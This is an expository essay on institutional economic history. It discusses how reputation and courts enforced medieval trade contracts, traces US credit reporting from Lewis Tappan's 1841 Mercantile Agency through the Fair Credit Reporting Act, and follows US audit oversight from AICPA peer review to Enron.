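Reputation, by contrast, fails when traders are far apart. In the same example, δ is 0.6 and people right next to the victim are certain to hear his report. At θ = 1, a cheat expects to lose 0.6 in future trade, however far away his victim is. But his gain from cheating grows with the size of the deal and exceeds that loss beyond a distance of about 0.41. Reputation therefore covers small deals between close traders, while courts cover large deals between distant ones.

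Even close traders can cheat each other when local trade is the most valuable. At θ = −1, a trader gains 0.4 by cheating a next-door neighbour and loses only about 0.3 in expected trade. The most valuable local deals therefore break down, while less valuable deals between distant traders survive. Dixit had expected small, similar communities to govern themselves best under these conditions.

### Why courts weaken reputation

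Most traders have some access to both courts and reputation. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, reputation helps deter cheating when a court is too weak to do so on its own. Suppose a trader would gain 40 by cheating and expects to lose 30 in court. He cheats unless he also expects to lose at least 10 in later trade.

Courts can weaken a seller's incentive to protect his reputation. Suppose a buyer hears that a weaver sent someone bad cloth last month. Without a court, the buyer refuses to deal with him. But if the buyer can sue, and the order is large enough to be worth suing over, he can expect good cloth and has no reason to turn down a profitable deal. The weaver therefore keeps some of his trade after cheating, which makes him less careful about his reputation in every deal, including small ones where no victim would sue.

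Other scholars had suggested that law drives out informal trust, for example because insisting on legal terms signals suspicion. Masten and Prüfer's explanation requires only that a known cheat becomes worth trading with again, even if no one's attitude changes.

Putting their numbers into their formulas gives these limits:

| Value of distance (θ) | Where reputation works alone | Where courts work alone | Where reputation works once courts exist |
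| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Up to 0.25 | Nowhere | Up to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Up to 0.36 | From 0.79 | Up to about 0.16 |
| 1 | Up to 0.41 | From 0.39 | Nowhere |

At θ = 0.5 there is a wide gap in which neither courts nor reputation can support a deal, and introducing courts widens it. At θ = 1, courts cut the expected loss of someone who cheats a next-door neighbour from 0.6 to about 0.31, less than the 0.4 he gains. Reputation then deters nobody, and the victims of small frauds still can't afford to sue. The share of meetings that lead to honest trade falls slightly, from 53% to 49%, but traders realise 61% of the potential profit instead of 41% because the deals that courts protect are larger.

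Small deals collapse completely in the example partly because no pair is assumed to meet twice. A baker and a miller who deal every week can punish each other without a court or gossip. Still, the example shows that a court can leave some traders worse protected even if it judges fairly and makes trade as a whole more profitable.

### Larger ships and more markets

Masten and Prüfer use the model to explain European history through a gradual rise in θ. In the early Middle Ages, piracy and poor transport made distant trade unattractive, so θ was negative. As travel became safer, merchants began to carry goods valuable enough to justify the journey, such as spices, silk and furs. Reputation suited this trade because merchants sold these goods in a few places, to people they knew or could find out about.

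The largest commercial ships of the early Middle Ages carried under 75 tons. From about 1180 to 1200, shipbuilders began to run horizontal beams through the sides of the hull, which let them build larger, sturdier ships, and maximum capacity roughly doubled. By 1600 it had reached at least 500 tons in northern Europe and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean. Merchants could now ship timber, grain and stone, and they had more places to sell them. In 21 English counties alone, the crown licensed over 300 new markets between 1200 and 1349, although most were inland and had no direct connection with long-distance trade.

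On this account, merchants had increasing reason to trade with people outside their usual circle, and they needed courts to protect those deals because gossip could not. The explanation depends on whom merchants traded with, whereas Milgrom and colleagues emphasise how much they traded. A town could therefore double its trade with the same partners without needing more courts.

Masten and Prüfer (2013), an earlier working paper with the same model, concentrated on Europe. The published version added a comparison with Asia, where large empires governed much of China and India while European states were still small and divided. Merchants in China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) relied mainly on guilds, middlemen who guaranteed contracts, and associations of people from the same native place. If a strong state were enough to make merchants use courts, Asian merchants would be expected to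 have done so before European ones.

Masten and Prüfer attribute this partly to transport. Much more Asian trade had to go overland, and at the end of the sixteenth century a typical Chinese ship carried between 20 and 200 tons. With fewer new goods and ports, merchants could keep dealing within familiar networks. Masten and Prüfer also cite Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini's explanation that Chinese kinship organisations worked well enough to reduce the need for courts. The comparison can't easily separate these explanations, since we would expect close networks under both.

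### Whether states simply grew stronger

The growing-state explanation has two versions. In one, rulers wanted control and took cases away from merchant courts that worked better than their own. In the other, public courts improved and merchants chose to use them.

Masten and Prüfer object that English kings could have enforced merchants' contracts long before they did. According to a legal treatise of about 1188, the king's court did not customarily protect private agreements. Its judges were already hearing cases about land, injuries and crime, so the court was evidently strong enough to act. Masten and Prüfer also doubt that state courts became much cheaper or more effective over time.

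This argument is a good reply to the idea that twelfth-century kings were eager to take over commercial cases, but it is less convincing for the later period when the central courts gained most of that business. By then common lawyers were fighting the Admiralty for jurisdiction, and Mansfield's speed in deciding cases later drew business from rival courts.

The model allows for the second version, in which courts improved. If better judges raise the chance of proving a valid claim from 0.45 to 0.6, suing becomes worthwhile at θ = 1 from a distance of about 0.11 instead of 0.39, so many more disputes can go to court even though trade hasn't changed. A lower cost of suing has a similar effect. Merchants may therefore have turned to courts because trade changed, because courts improved, or for both reasons, and we can't determine from the model which mattered more.

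India is a useful case because its courts changed abruptly. Masten and Prüfer report that when the British introduced English-style courts more systematically, the new courts quickly undermined the traditional forums for settling disputes. They could enforce their own decisions and compel witnesses to attend. This fits the finding that courts weaken private enforcement, but it also suggests that what a state offers matters regardless of changes in trade. However, trade with Europe was also growing, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the courts.

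But power alone doesn't make a state a good enforcer. Ogilvie argues in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished while rulers provided services to everyone and declined when rulers favoured privileged groups. Merchants needed a state strong enough to collect debts but restrained enough not to take their goods. Philip IV's officials had taken merchants' goods at Lagny.

### How well the models fit the evidence

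Milgrom and colleagues set their game-theoretic model of private judges at the Champagne fairs, but the evidence that officials ran the courts there means the fairs don't fit the model. Their paper already allowed that the judge might be a local official. It also described the fairs as jailing merchants caught cheating there, a penalty the model doesn't include.

Their model still explains how a small amount of information can make strangers trustworthy. A public official could keep a record of that information as well as a merchant could, and would need it most against debtors beyond his reach. Their account of the transition is harder to defend. If the fairs could already compel debtors while trade there was still growing, merchants did not switch to compulsion later to save the cost of queries.

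Masten and Prüfer's model is less tied to one place, but their history also begins with merchants who relied mainly on reputation. They acknowledge "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the claim that fear of exclusion made merchants obey merchant courts. They suggest that the threat may have worked so well that merchants seldom had to carry it out. That is possible, but the documents would look much the same if merchants had rarely relied on the threat.

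The model's account of courts fits Champagne better, since merchants from places far apart did use public courts there. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) also describe a group of Sienese merchants who refused in 1224–5 to lend an abbey 3,000 livres unless the count guaranteed the loan. The order of events is a problem here too, because under the model, reputation should have been enough while the fairs were growing.

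Evidence on transport costs weakens the shipping explanation for one of the most important trades of the period, between Italy and northwest Europe. Edwards and Ogilvie cite research by Van der Wee and Munro showing that this trade's move from land to sea, which began in the 1270s, raised transport costs. The land route from Venice to Bruges was about a fifth as long as the sea route. Larger ships may still have made timber and grain cheaper to move around northern Europe, so the explanation could hold there.

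The timing also fits the theory only loosely. Ships began to improve around 1180, and England let merchants register debts from 1283, which is about the right time for the theory. But the common-law courts began to claim commercial cases generally only after 1613, more than four centuries after ships began to improve. The model doesn't predict how quickly merchants would respond, so it is hard to say whether that delay counts against it.

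The growing-state explanation is most convincing when applied to particular courts that became faster, more knowledgeable or easier to use. It is less convincing as a claim about state power, because English kings long left contracts alone and Chinese merchants made little use of the courts of a large empire. Changes in trade probably increased demand for public enforcement, but merchants could turn to it only where a court would hear them.

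A court's power to compel payment also doesn't fully replace information about the debtor, because the court can seize only what he still owns. If a shopkeeper buys goods on credit and then goes bankrupt, the seller may win his case and recover almost nothing. Even with a good court, sellers benefit from finding out beforehand whether a buyer can pay.

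## Credit reporting from private files to federal statute, 1841 to 2026

In the 1830s, New York wholesalers of dry goods, such as cloth and clothing, sold on credit to shopkeepers all over the United States, who repaid them from their sales. Suing a distant shopkeeper who didn't pay was often hopeless. *The Untold History of Transparency* (Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, 2014) describes collection laws that varied from state to state and sometimes did almost nothing for the creditor. Letters of recommendation were unreliable too. An 1861 essay describes a man who arrived with a dozen or more, though the writer of one had separately posted a warning against him.

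Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the financial panic of 1837, began selling credit information in 1841. According to Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a book on credit rating, correspondents around the country, often attorneys and bankers, wrote to his Mercantile Agency in New York about the character and solvency of firms near them. Clerks edited the letters and copied them into the agency's books. A subscriber with an order from an unknown shop in Ohio could then ask what the agency had recorded about it before shipping the goods.

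By August 1841 Tappan had 133 subscribers, mostly in dry goods. He invited other merchants to test the service for free by bringing a list of the bad debts they had made since the agency opened and checking how each debtor had stood on its books at the time of the sale. This was a good test of whether the agency would have caught a bad payer, but it couldn't show how many reliable shopkeepers the agency had wrongly described as risky, because the lists included only bad debts.

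### Libel suits against the mercantile agencies

The agency grew quickly. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency* dates the agency's Boston branch to 1843 and its Philadelphia branch to 1845, and counts offices in eighteen cities by 1861. A rival, Bradstreet, opened in 1849. Like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, the agencies answered queries about strangers, but they did not hear the stranger's side. The conference paper *Clarke has obtained Reports* notes that businesses could not get copies of the reports on themselves. In 1851 a correspondent of the *New York Times* called the trade "evil speaking for the sake of gain".

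In July 1848 Tappan's agency recorded that someone had sued the firm of Horace and John Beardsley, brothers from Norwalk, Ohio, and that John's wife had reportedly filed for divorce. John, who was in New York to buy goods, heard the rumours and traced them to the agency. Tappan promised to make further inquiries. In August the agency recorded a confirmation from the same informant, along with more rumours, and the brothers sued for libel.

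*Beardsley et al. v. Tappan* (Circuit Court, S.D. New York, 1851) records the judge's instructions to the jury. He thought the agency useful, and accepted that Tappan might have been protected if he had personally given the information to an inquiring merchant in confidence. This protection, called a qualified privilege, covers a damaging statement made honestly to someone with a proper reason to know it. But Tappan's clerks could also read the books, and the judge held that the privilege did not extend to them. The jury awarded the Beardsleys $10,000.

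The rule seriously threatened a business with some twenty clerks, but the Circuit Court upheld it in an 1867 opinion refusing a new trial. Justice Nelson worried that legalising the agencies would put some merchants under "an organized system of espionage and inquisition" for the benefit of others, but that outlawing them might restrict a seller's right to ask about a customer. The Supreme Court later reversed the judgment because the jury had heard inadmissible evidence from the divorce case, and did not rule on the privilege.

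Other courts gave credit agencies more protection. In *Trussell v. Scarlett* (1882), the federal circuit court in Maryland treated a good-faith report to a subscriber with an interest in the matter as privileged. Blair and Maurer's *Statute Law and Common Law* (1984) found that every American jurisdiction except Georgia and Idaho adopted a privilege for credit agencies between the 1860s and the early twentieth century. To overcome it, a plaintiff generally had to prove malice, which most courts took to mean ill will, bad faith or reckless disregard for the truth, so carelessness alone was not enough.

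Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage dispute historians' usual inference that the courts came to approve of the agencies and so made their growth possible. In the archive of R.G. Dun, as Tappan's agency became known, they found a brief from about 1907 in which the company's lawyers judged the privilege limited at best. American judges had refused to apply it to many of the products that the agencies sold. Ten boxes of legal records, mostly from 1870 to 1900, show the company settling claims and working to stop suits before trial. Published decisions are therefore a skewed sample, because Dun could settle the cases it expected to lose.

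The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A privilege for confidential answers to interested subscribers could be widely accepted and still leave printed ratings open to libel claims, because those went to people with no interest in the particular merchant. The archive also shows that the agencies sold the riskier products anyway and treated libel claims as a cost of business. A merchant who found out about a false report against him had a claim that was hard to win but might be worth a settlement.

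### Files on shoppers, and on their habits

Bureaus that reported on ordinary consumers appeared in the late nineteenth century. Most were cooperatives or nonprofits that local merchants set up to pool their customers' credit histories and help collect debts (Hunt 2005, *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America*). Retailers were then the main source of consumer credit. State laws capped interest on small cash loans, but shops could get around the cap by charging more for goods sold on credit.

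From 1906 a national trade association, later called Associated Credit Bureaus, helped members exchange files between cities. It issued scrip that members used to pay one another for reports. Membership rose from fewer than 100 bureaus in 1916 to 800 in 1927, and doubled by 1955. By 1960, according to the association, its members together covered every consumer who borrowed. They issued 60 million reports in a single year using only filing cabinets, the post and the telephone.

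Local bureaus were less useful to banks that wanted to issue credit cards regionally or nationally. The banks were also automating their records and expected to exchange data electronically. The Los Angeles bureau computerised first, in 1965, and New York and San Francisco followed in 1967. Four of the association's members had computers in 1969, and 80 did by 1975. The largest bureaus bought others, and three of them, today called Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reached national coverage in the 1980s.

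Insurers and employers often wanted to know more than whether someone paid his bills, so agencies produced what the law now calls investigative reports. An investigator questioned neighbours and associates about a person's moral reputation, drinking, sexual preferences and way of life. The leading firm was the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, which later became Equifax. Blair and Maurer cite a case against another agency whose investigator spent thirty minutes preparing a damaging report.

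The person described in a credit report usually knew nothing about it. According to the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003), the consumer protection agency's testimony to Congress, bureaus' contracts prohibited users from showing reports to consumers. Someone who learned of an error anyway had no established way to challenge it. Hunt adds that some bureaus discouraged lenders from even admitting that they had obtained a report.

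### Why lenders did not make the bureaus more careful

The risk of losing customers kept credit bureaus accurate to some extent, but those customers were lenders, who care much more about some errors than others. A lender may lose the whole loan when a report omits a real default, but loses only the profit when a false default leads it to turn away a good borrower. Hunt therefore expects credit files to contain more false defaults than omitted real ones.

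Suppose a bureau hears that an applicant once defaulted but can't confirm it. If the story is true, he will default again and the lender will lose 1,000. If it is false, a lender who refuses him gives up a profit of 50. A lender considering only its own money wants the story in the file if the chance that it is true is above about 5%. But a wrongly refused applicant might also lose 300, because he has to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Once his loss is counted too, the story belongs in the file only if the chance is at least 26%, but nobody in the transaction has a reason to use that higher threshold.

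Blair and Maurer add that wrongly approving a borrower is easier to notice than wrongly refusing one. If a borrower defaults, the loan officer's superior knows that someone made a mistake, but no one finds out when the officer refuses a person who would have paid. A bureau that approves too many bad risks will lose subscribers, while one that condemns too many good ones may look admirably cautious. They compare the person described to an innocent bystander at an accident, because he has no contract with the bureau and so can't pay it to be more careful or take his business away. Going to another lender may not help him either if most lenders use the same files.

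Credit applicants are in a worse position than the third parties in the research on fines and pollution. Customers in those cases mostly had no reason to care about the victims, but a lender can benefit from the caution that harms an applicant.

Hunt allows that bureaus had some incentive to be accurate. Lenders supply much of the data from their own systems and want it to be usable. They also gain when a good borrower corrects his file, which gives bureaus some reason to handle complaints. But the consumer probably gets more of the benefit from a correction, while lenders bear more of the cost of the complaints system, so bureaus left alone are likely to spend too little on it. Hunt's argument rests on incentives, as there was very little data on how many errors the files contained until shortly before Hunt wrote.

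Libel law did not fill the gap either. Blair and Maurer think the privilege lasted partly because the agencies were repeatedly in court, often on similar facts in different states. The agencies could settle some cases, fight others and appeal the ones likely to produce a favourable rule. A plaintiff wanted compensation for one report and had no stake in the next case.

### The bargain of 1970

In 1968 a House subcommittee on privacy was examining a proposal for a federal data bank when it learned how much information private companies already held on computers. It arranged further hearings on the credit bureaus and held one on the Retail Credit Company. Blair and Maurer note that Congress's inquiries in this period focused more on privacy than on accuracy.

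Before the hearings on credit bureaus, the subcommittee's chairman pressed the industry to act, and its trade association issued guidelines for members. Voluntary codes sometimes hold off legislation, but soon after Congress received this one, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin introduced the first version of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. His staff and the industry's lobbyists spent more than a year negotiating a compromise, which the Senate passed in November 1969.

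Representative Leonor Sullivan then introduced a stricter bill in the House. Under it, the Federal Reserve Board would have written detailed regulations and, on request, examined the agencies' questionnaires to decide whether the information was relevant or unduly infringed privacy. The Board did not want this role. In an internal memorandum, *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Cardon (1970) attached a draft reply to the House committee. The draft stated that the Board had "virtually no contact" with the agencies and that many firms were understood to have their own procedures for correcting unfair treatment. It gave no judgment on whether federal rules would be worth their cost.

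The industry now had a reason to support Proxmire's version. At its urging, he attached the compromise to a popular bill, and the House negotiators accepted it just before the session ended. The president signed it in October 1970. According to *Testimony and Statement for the Record* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the Act took effect in April 1971 and Proxmire spent the next ten years trying to broaden it.

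As a compromise, the Act let consumers sue a bureau that negligently violated it and recover their losses and legal fees. In return, it barred most state-law suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information that consumers had obtained through its disclosure rules. Consumers could still sue over false information furnished with malice or intent to injure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the Act but could not write substantive regulations under it.

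Blair and Maurer think the Act left consumers better off, because the common law had already required malice in almost every state and the new federal claim did not. They would have preferred strict liability, under which a bureau pays for any harmful error, however careful it was. In their analysis, bureaus would take the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence, since preventing an error is worthwhile only when it costs less than the expected harm. The rules differ in who bears the cost of the remaining errors. Under negligence, the person described does, although the Act's correction procedure lets him undo part of the damage.

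### What the Act requires

Congress amended the Act substantially in 1996 and 2003. The main duties are as follows.

| Year | Bureaus | Lenders and others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | Release reports only for permitted purposes; drop most adverse items after seven years; use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy"; disclose the substance of files; recheck disputed items | Tell people refused credit or insurance because of a report which bureau supplied it |
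| 1996 | Finish rechecking within 30 days and send the result in writing | Avoid supplying data they know to be wrong; help to correct errors |
| 2003 | Provide free yearly reports from the national bureaus; place fraud alerts for victims of identity theft | Accept disputes directly from consumers; give notice when a report leads to materially worse terms as well as to a refusal |

The list of permitted purposes includes decisions on credit, insurance and employment. *How the FCRA Regulates Big Data* (Hoofnagle, 2013) describes this as a whitelist, because any use not on the list is forbidden. Recent proposals for regulating large collections of data tend instead to allow any analysis and restrict certain decisions.

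An error in a file is not by itself a violation. Courts ask whether the bureau used the procedures that a reasonably prudent person would have used, and they have weighed the benefits of greater accuracy against its cost. As checking becomes cheaper, a bureau may therefore have to do more of it to comply, even if the statute's wording stays the same.

The amendments also gave the industry things it wanted. The 1996 amendments made it easier for affiliated companies to share reports and for lenders to buy lists of people who met their criteria for a credit offer. In 2003 Congress made permanent a temporary ban on new state rules in certain areas of credit reporting. The industry had argued that different state rules would fragment its files and raise its costs. Hunt puts the direct cost of the new duties that came with the permanent ban at more than $100 million.

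### Enforcement and measured errors

In a review of the Act's first fifty years, the FTC (2020) dated its first cases to 1972, when it accused the Credit Bureau of Lorain of not requiring members to certify why they wanted reports. In 1991 it took action against TRW over files that mixed up different people. In 2000 it ordered Trans Union to stop selling marketing lists based on credit files. ChoicePoint, which had failed to check its customers properly before a breach affecting 163,000 consumers, paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million in redress in 2006. A 2010 law also gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a role in enforcement. Over the following decade the FTC brought more than 30 actions, including some against companies that screened tenants and job applicants.

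An FTC case against Equifax bears most directly on the argument about incentives. The commission alleged that the company rewarded its investigators for finding negative information. An administrative judge agreed in 1977, and in 1980 the commission ordered Equifax to stop pressing its staff for such information, reasoning that they would be tempted to make it up. A federal appeals court set aside part of the order in 1982 because the evidence did not show an unreasonable risk of inaccuracy. Blair and Maurer still take the practice as a sign that users wanted a steady supply of negative information. The case is stronger evidence that Equifax pressed its investigators for negative information than that this pressure led to false reports.

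Measuring errors is difficult because the bureau doesn't know the truth about the consumer, and consumers who check their files are not typical. According to trade association figures for 1989, consumers requested 9 million reports, disputed about 3 million and got about 2 million changed, though some of the changes were routine updates. In 2002, lenders and other suppliers confirmed an error in about 10% of disputed items at the three national bureaus. The bureaus deleted another 16% because nobody completed the investigation in time.

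An industry study from the early 1990s examined whether errors in credit reports changed lending decisions. Of nearly 16,000 people whom lenders had refused, only 36, or 0.2%, had the decision reversed after a correction. But most of them never asked for their reports. A quarter of those who asked disputed something, and about 14% of the disputes led to a reversal, which implies that only about 1,000 people asked. Between 3% and 4% of them had the decision reversed. The rate may be lower for the rest, since people who suspect an error are more likely to check, but 0.2% almost certainly understates how often errors changed decisions.

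The 2003 amendments required the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports, and it reported to Congress in 2013. In the first major study to involve consumers, lenders, bureaus and the company behind the main credit score, one in five consumers had an error on at least one of their three reports. Many errors have little effect, however. Hunt describes simulations by Federal Reserve economists in which correcting common problems usually raised a credit score by only a few points on average. The effects were larger for people with low scores or short credit histories.

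These numbers show that errors remained common after four decades of regulation, but not whether the Act reduced them, because no comparable measurement exists from the 1960s. The Act's effect on secrecy is easier to see, since a refused applicant now learns which bureau to contact and can find out what it holds on them.

### Whether the Act froze the industry

In a 2011 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jim Harper, a critic of the Act, compared its results with Proxmire's goals. In Cato's *Information Regulation Hasn't Worked*, he pointed out that, by consumer advocates' own account, most of the problems Proxmire described still existed. Cato's summary of the study also claims that regulation has kept the industry from changing much while information technology changed enormously, and that Congress, by overriding the common law, removed lawsuits that could have pushed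 bureaus to treat consumers better.

Harper returned to the subject after the Equifax data breach in two Competitive Enterprise Institute pieces. In *Equifax Data Breach Evidence that Congress Should Deregulate Credit Reporting*, he called the industry "cartelized" and suggested that protection from liability had made Equifax less careful with people's data. But in *The Equifax Breach and Regulation*, he accepted that some things had improved under the Act.

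Hunt's figures are hard to reconcile with the charge of stagnation. Over the three decades to about 2002, the annual number of reports issued rose tenfold while employment in the industry stayed about the same. Loan approval times fell from weeks to minutes. Specialised bureaus also emerged to serve landlords, telephone companies and shops that accept cheques. Harper could answer that most of this is the same service done faster, and productivity figures don't show whether a less regulated market would have produced something different.

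The Act is probably not the main reason that a few large bureaus dominate credit reporting. The trade association's membership peaked at about 2,200 in 1965, five years before the Act. Two thirds of its members in 1975 were in towns of 20,000 people or fewer, and most bureaus were too small to afford the computers of the time. A bureau also becomes more useful to each lender as more lenders join, so one would expect a few large bureaus to dominate with or without regulation. In most developed countries, a handful of bureaus issue most reports. Compliance costs may have hurt small bureaus, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of computers.

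Harper's point about lawsuits deserves more weight. The common law served consumers poorly, since they had to discover a secret report and then prove malice, but it had started to change. Blair and Maurer cite a Florida court that declined in 1972 to follow a 1918 precedent for the privilege, and a 1975 Georgia decision that refused to favour a "commercial Goliath" over an individual whom careless reporting could ruin. Courts might have gone on to develop their own negligence rule, but this might have taken decades, and the agencies' practice of settling awkward cases would have slowed them. As the Cato summary itself concedes, no one can know how the industry would have evolved.

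### What stayed private

Under the Act, private companies still collect credit information, organise it as they choose and sell it, but they must follow public rules about accuracy, access and use. No federal agency keeps the files, and American lenders have no general duty to contribute to them. Some other countries created public registries or required lenders to share credit information.

Because sharing data is voluntary, the bureaus still have to police the companies that supply it. In the late 1990s, lenders accounting for half of all consumer credit stopped reporting credit limits and highest balances on at least some of their card accounts. They may have wanted to hide good customers from competitors. Bank regulators warned that incomplete files could harm lending decisions, and the leading bureaus announced that they would restrict access for lenders that withheld data. Some lenders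 then resumed reporting. In 1999, about a third of revolving accounts at one large bureau lacked a credit limit. A study of a large bureau's files in 2003 found that 14% did.

Exclusion was a credible threat here because the lenders that withheld data also needed the files. Consumers, whose scores suffered when a credit limit was missing, could make no such threat, so they rely on the Act's duties and penalties.

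The credit reporting industry began with reports on businesses, but the Act still largely excludes them. It protects a "consumer", defined as an individual, and covers credit for personal, family or household purposes. Under the common law, judges had applied the same privilege whether the injured party was an individual or a firm. After 1970, some courts became more willing to find malice in business credit cases, but according to Blair and Maurer, most still refused to let a firm sue for simple negligence.

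This division probably owes more to politics than to economics. The hearings of the 1960s were about personal privacy, and a consumer movement was pressing for a law. Yet a false report can harm a firm for the same reason it can harm an individual, because neither is the customer who paid for the report. If a lender refuses a shopkeeper a personal loan because of a credit report, it must tell him which bureau supplied the report, and he can have the entry checked. If a wholesaler refuses his company goods on credit because of a mistaken report, the Act gives the company no right to learn the bureau's name or have the entry checked, so it is in much the same position as the Beardsleys in 1848.

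## Audit oversight from peer review to a public board, 1933 to 2026

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor checks them for shareholders who can't inspect the books themselves. Auditors test a sample of the entries against outside evidence, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance, asking customers what they owe, or counting the goods in a warehouse. They then publish an opinion, which is called clean if, as far as they can tell, the accounts follow the accounting rules in all important respects, and qualified if it lists exceptions.

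The audited company pays for the audit, although investors rely on it. No investor would want to pay alone. If a company has 10,000 equal shareholders and an audit costs $300,000, a shareholder who hired an auditor would pay all of it and the other 9,999 would benefit for free. When the company pays, each shareholder in effect contributes $30. The company may also recover the money through lower interest rates. If it owes $100 million and lenders charge half a percentage point less because they trust the accounts, it saves $500,000 a year.

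Unlike a credit bureau's customers, who wanted it to be cautious, a company's managers may want a lenient auditor and may be able to replace one who objects to their figures. *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* (Williams, 2022) gives the example of Penn Square, a bank that dismissed the accounting firm Arthur Young after it qualified its opinion on the bank's 1980 accounts. Penn Square then hired Peat Marwick, which gave a clean opinion on the next year's accounts. Three months later the bank was insolvent, and its failure caused heavy losses at larger banks.

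An auditor with a thousand clients has a good reason to refuse to approve one client's false accounts, because its signature is worth little to the other 999 if investors think it can be bought. However, investors can seldom tell a careful audit from a careless one until a company collapses, so someone else would have to check the auditors' work before then.

### Audits by law, standards by the profession

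Some large American companies hired auditors voluntarily in the early twentieth century. In 1932 the New York Stock Exchange began requiring audits of newly listed companies. The Securities Act of 1933 then required audited accounts from companies selling new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended this requirement to companies whose shares traded on an exchange. The 1934 law also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Neither law specified how to carry out an audit.

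A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins exposed a gap in audit practice. The company's president, Frank Coster, was really a convicted fraudster named Philip Musica, who invented sales to firms that did not exist. The accounts included about $21 million of imaginary assets. Musica hid much of the fraud in the inventory because he knew the auditors, Price Waterhouse, checked it only on paper. According to Williams, the SEC concluded that Price Waterhouse had followed accepted practice at the time, but noted that equally authoritative opinion favoured physical checks.

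In 1941 the SEC added a reference to "generally accepted" auditing standards to the auditor's opinion and left the profession to write the standards. A committee of accountants wrote them, including a rule that auditors must physically check inventory. The law therefore required companies to buy audits, but a private body set the standards for those audits.

In 1970 the railroad Penn Central declared what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its auditors had known that managers were using creative accounting to maximise reported profits, and had kept quiet. The SEC disciplined the auditors and, with the stock exchange and the profession, recommended that companies set up audit committees. These committees would appoint the auditor and deal with it directly, so the company would still pay the auditor but its managers would have less control over it. In 1973 investigators discovered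 that Equity Funding, an insurance seller, had created fictitious policies and counted the premiums as income. Three of its auditors went to prison.

In December 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee published a study known as the Metcalf report, which criticised the SEC for handing public authority to "narrow private interests". In 1978 Representative John Moss of California introduced a bill to create a statutory body under the SEC that would register and inspect audit firms, but the bill failed.

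By then the profession had offered an alternative. In 1977 its main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a section for firms that audited listed companies. Members would inspect one another, a practice the profession called peer review. From 1978 a Public Oversight Board, funded by members' dues and made up of prominent outsiders such as former officials, lawyers and bankers, would monitor the system. Williams describes the section as a direct response to the threat of government regulation. It is a clear case of forestalling, or voluntary action that reduces the demand for a law, and it held off a public inspector for a quarter of a century.

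### How a peer review worked

Membership was voluntary at first. The AICPA made reviews mandatory from 1988, and each firm that audited listed companies had one every three years. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) describes three ways to arrange a review. A firm could accept a team chosen by the AICPA, use a team from an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm itself. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews in the paper's sample, the firm under review chose the reviewing firm itself.

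The rules barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so. This ruled out the simplest exchange of favours. But the largest firms could realistically choose only one another as reviewers, so a reviewer could expect another of these firms to review it before long. The reviewer was also a competitor, however, and might win clients by exposing bad work.

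The reviewers examined a firm's system of quality control, meaning its procedures for keeping auditors independent of clients, training and assigning staff, choosing clients, supervising audits and checking that all this happened. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, which are the auditors' own record of what they checked. They then gave one of four opinions:

- clean, if they found no significant weaknesses
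- unmodified with weaknesses, if the weaknesses were significant but not serious
- modified, if the weaknesses were serious
- adverse, in very serious cases

In one adverse opinion, the reviewers judged five of the six audits they examined substandard. But they did not directly test whether the firm's conclusions about its clients were right. Critics argued that a firm could therefore pass by improving its paperwork and preparing its staff for the questions.

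Reviewers also excluded audits that were the subject of lawsuits. A separate committee of the profession considered whether the case pointed to a weakness in the firm's procedures, but did not decide whether the audit had failed. Firms understandably wanted this arrangement, since plaintiffs could have used a critical review in court, but it kept reviewers away from many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

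Deloitte & Touche carried out the last peer review of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, in 2001 and gave it a clean opinion. Andersen announced the result in early January 2002, a month after its client Enron filed for bankruptcy.

### Whether anyone used the reviews

Hilary and Lennox tested whether peer reviews were worthless, as the Andersen case might suggest, by checking whether companies changed auditors after reading them. For reviews issued between 1997 and 2003, they counted the clients that each audit firm gained and lost in the following twelve months. They excluded cases where the auditor had resigned, because good auditors often resign from risky clients. They also excluded Andersen, whose review had finished as the Enron scandal was starting.

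| Opinion | Net change in clients over the next year |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with significant weaknesses | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | −6.8% |

Two further results make it less likely that clients already knew which firms were bad and would have left them anyway. Opinions had no significant link to firms' gains and losses of clients in the twelve months before publication. Clients also reacted only to weaknesses that they could not have seen for themselves.

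This is good evidence that the reviews contained real information, though mostly about small firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client, and three quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. Hilary and Lennox had only one review for each firm because the AICPA told them it kept no copies of earlier ones. They also warn that reviewers may have missed serious weaknesses, and clients could not have reacted to weaknesses that the reviews left out.

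The penalty was also modest. A firm with 100 clients would lose about seven after a modified or adverse opinion. The study assumes that the average client prefers a good auditor because credible accounts make capital cheaper, and the results support this. But a company hiding its losses might prefer an auditor with a bad review. Peer review could therefore help honest companies choose auditors while doing little to protect investors from dishonest companies.

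### Enron, WorldCom and the Act of 2002

In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, an energy trader in Houston, more than half for services other than the audit. That was too small a share of Andersen's worldwide revenue, about $9 billion a year, to seem worth risking the firm's name, but the partners who worked on Enron depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. Andersen staff began shredding their records when they heard that the SEC was asking about Enron's accounts.

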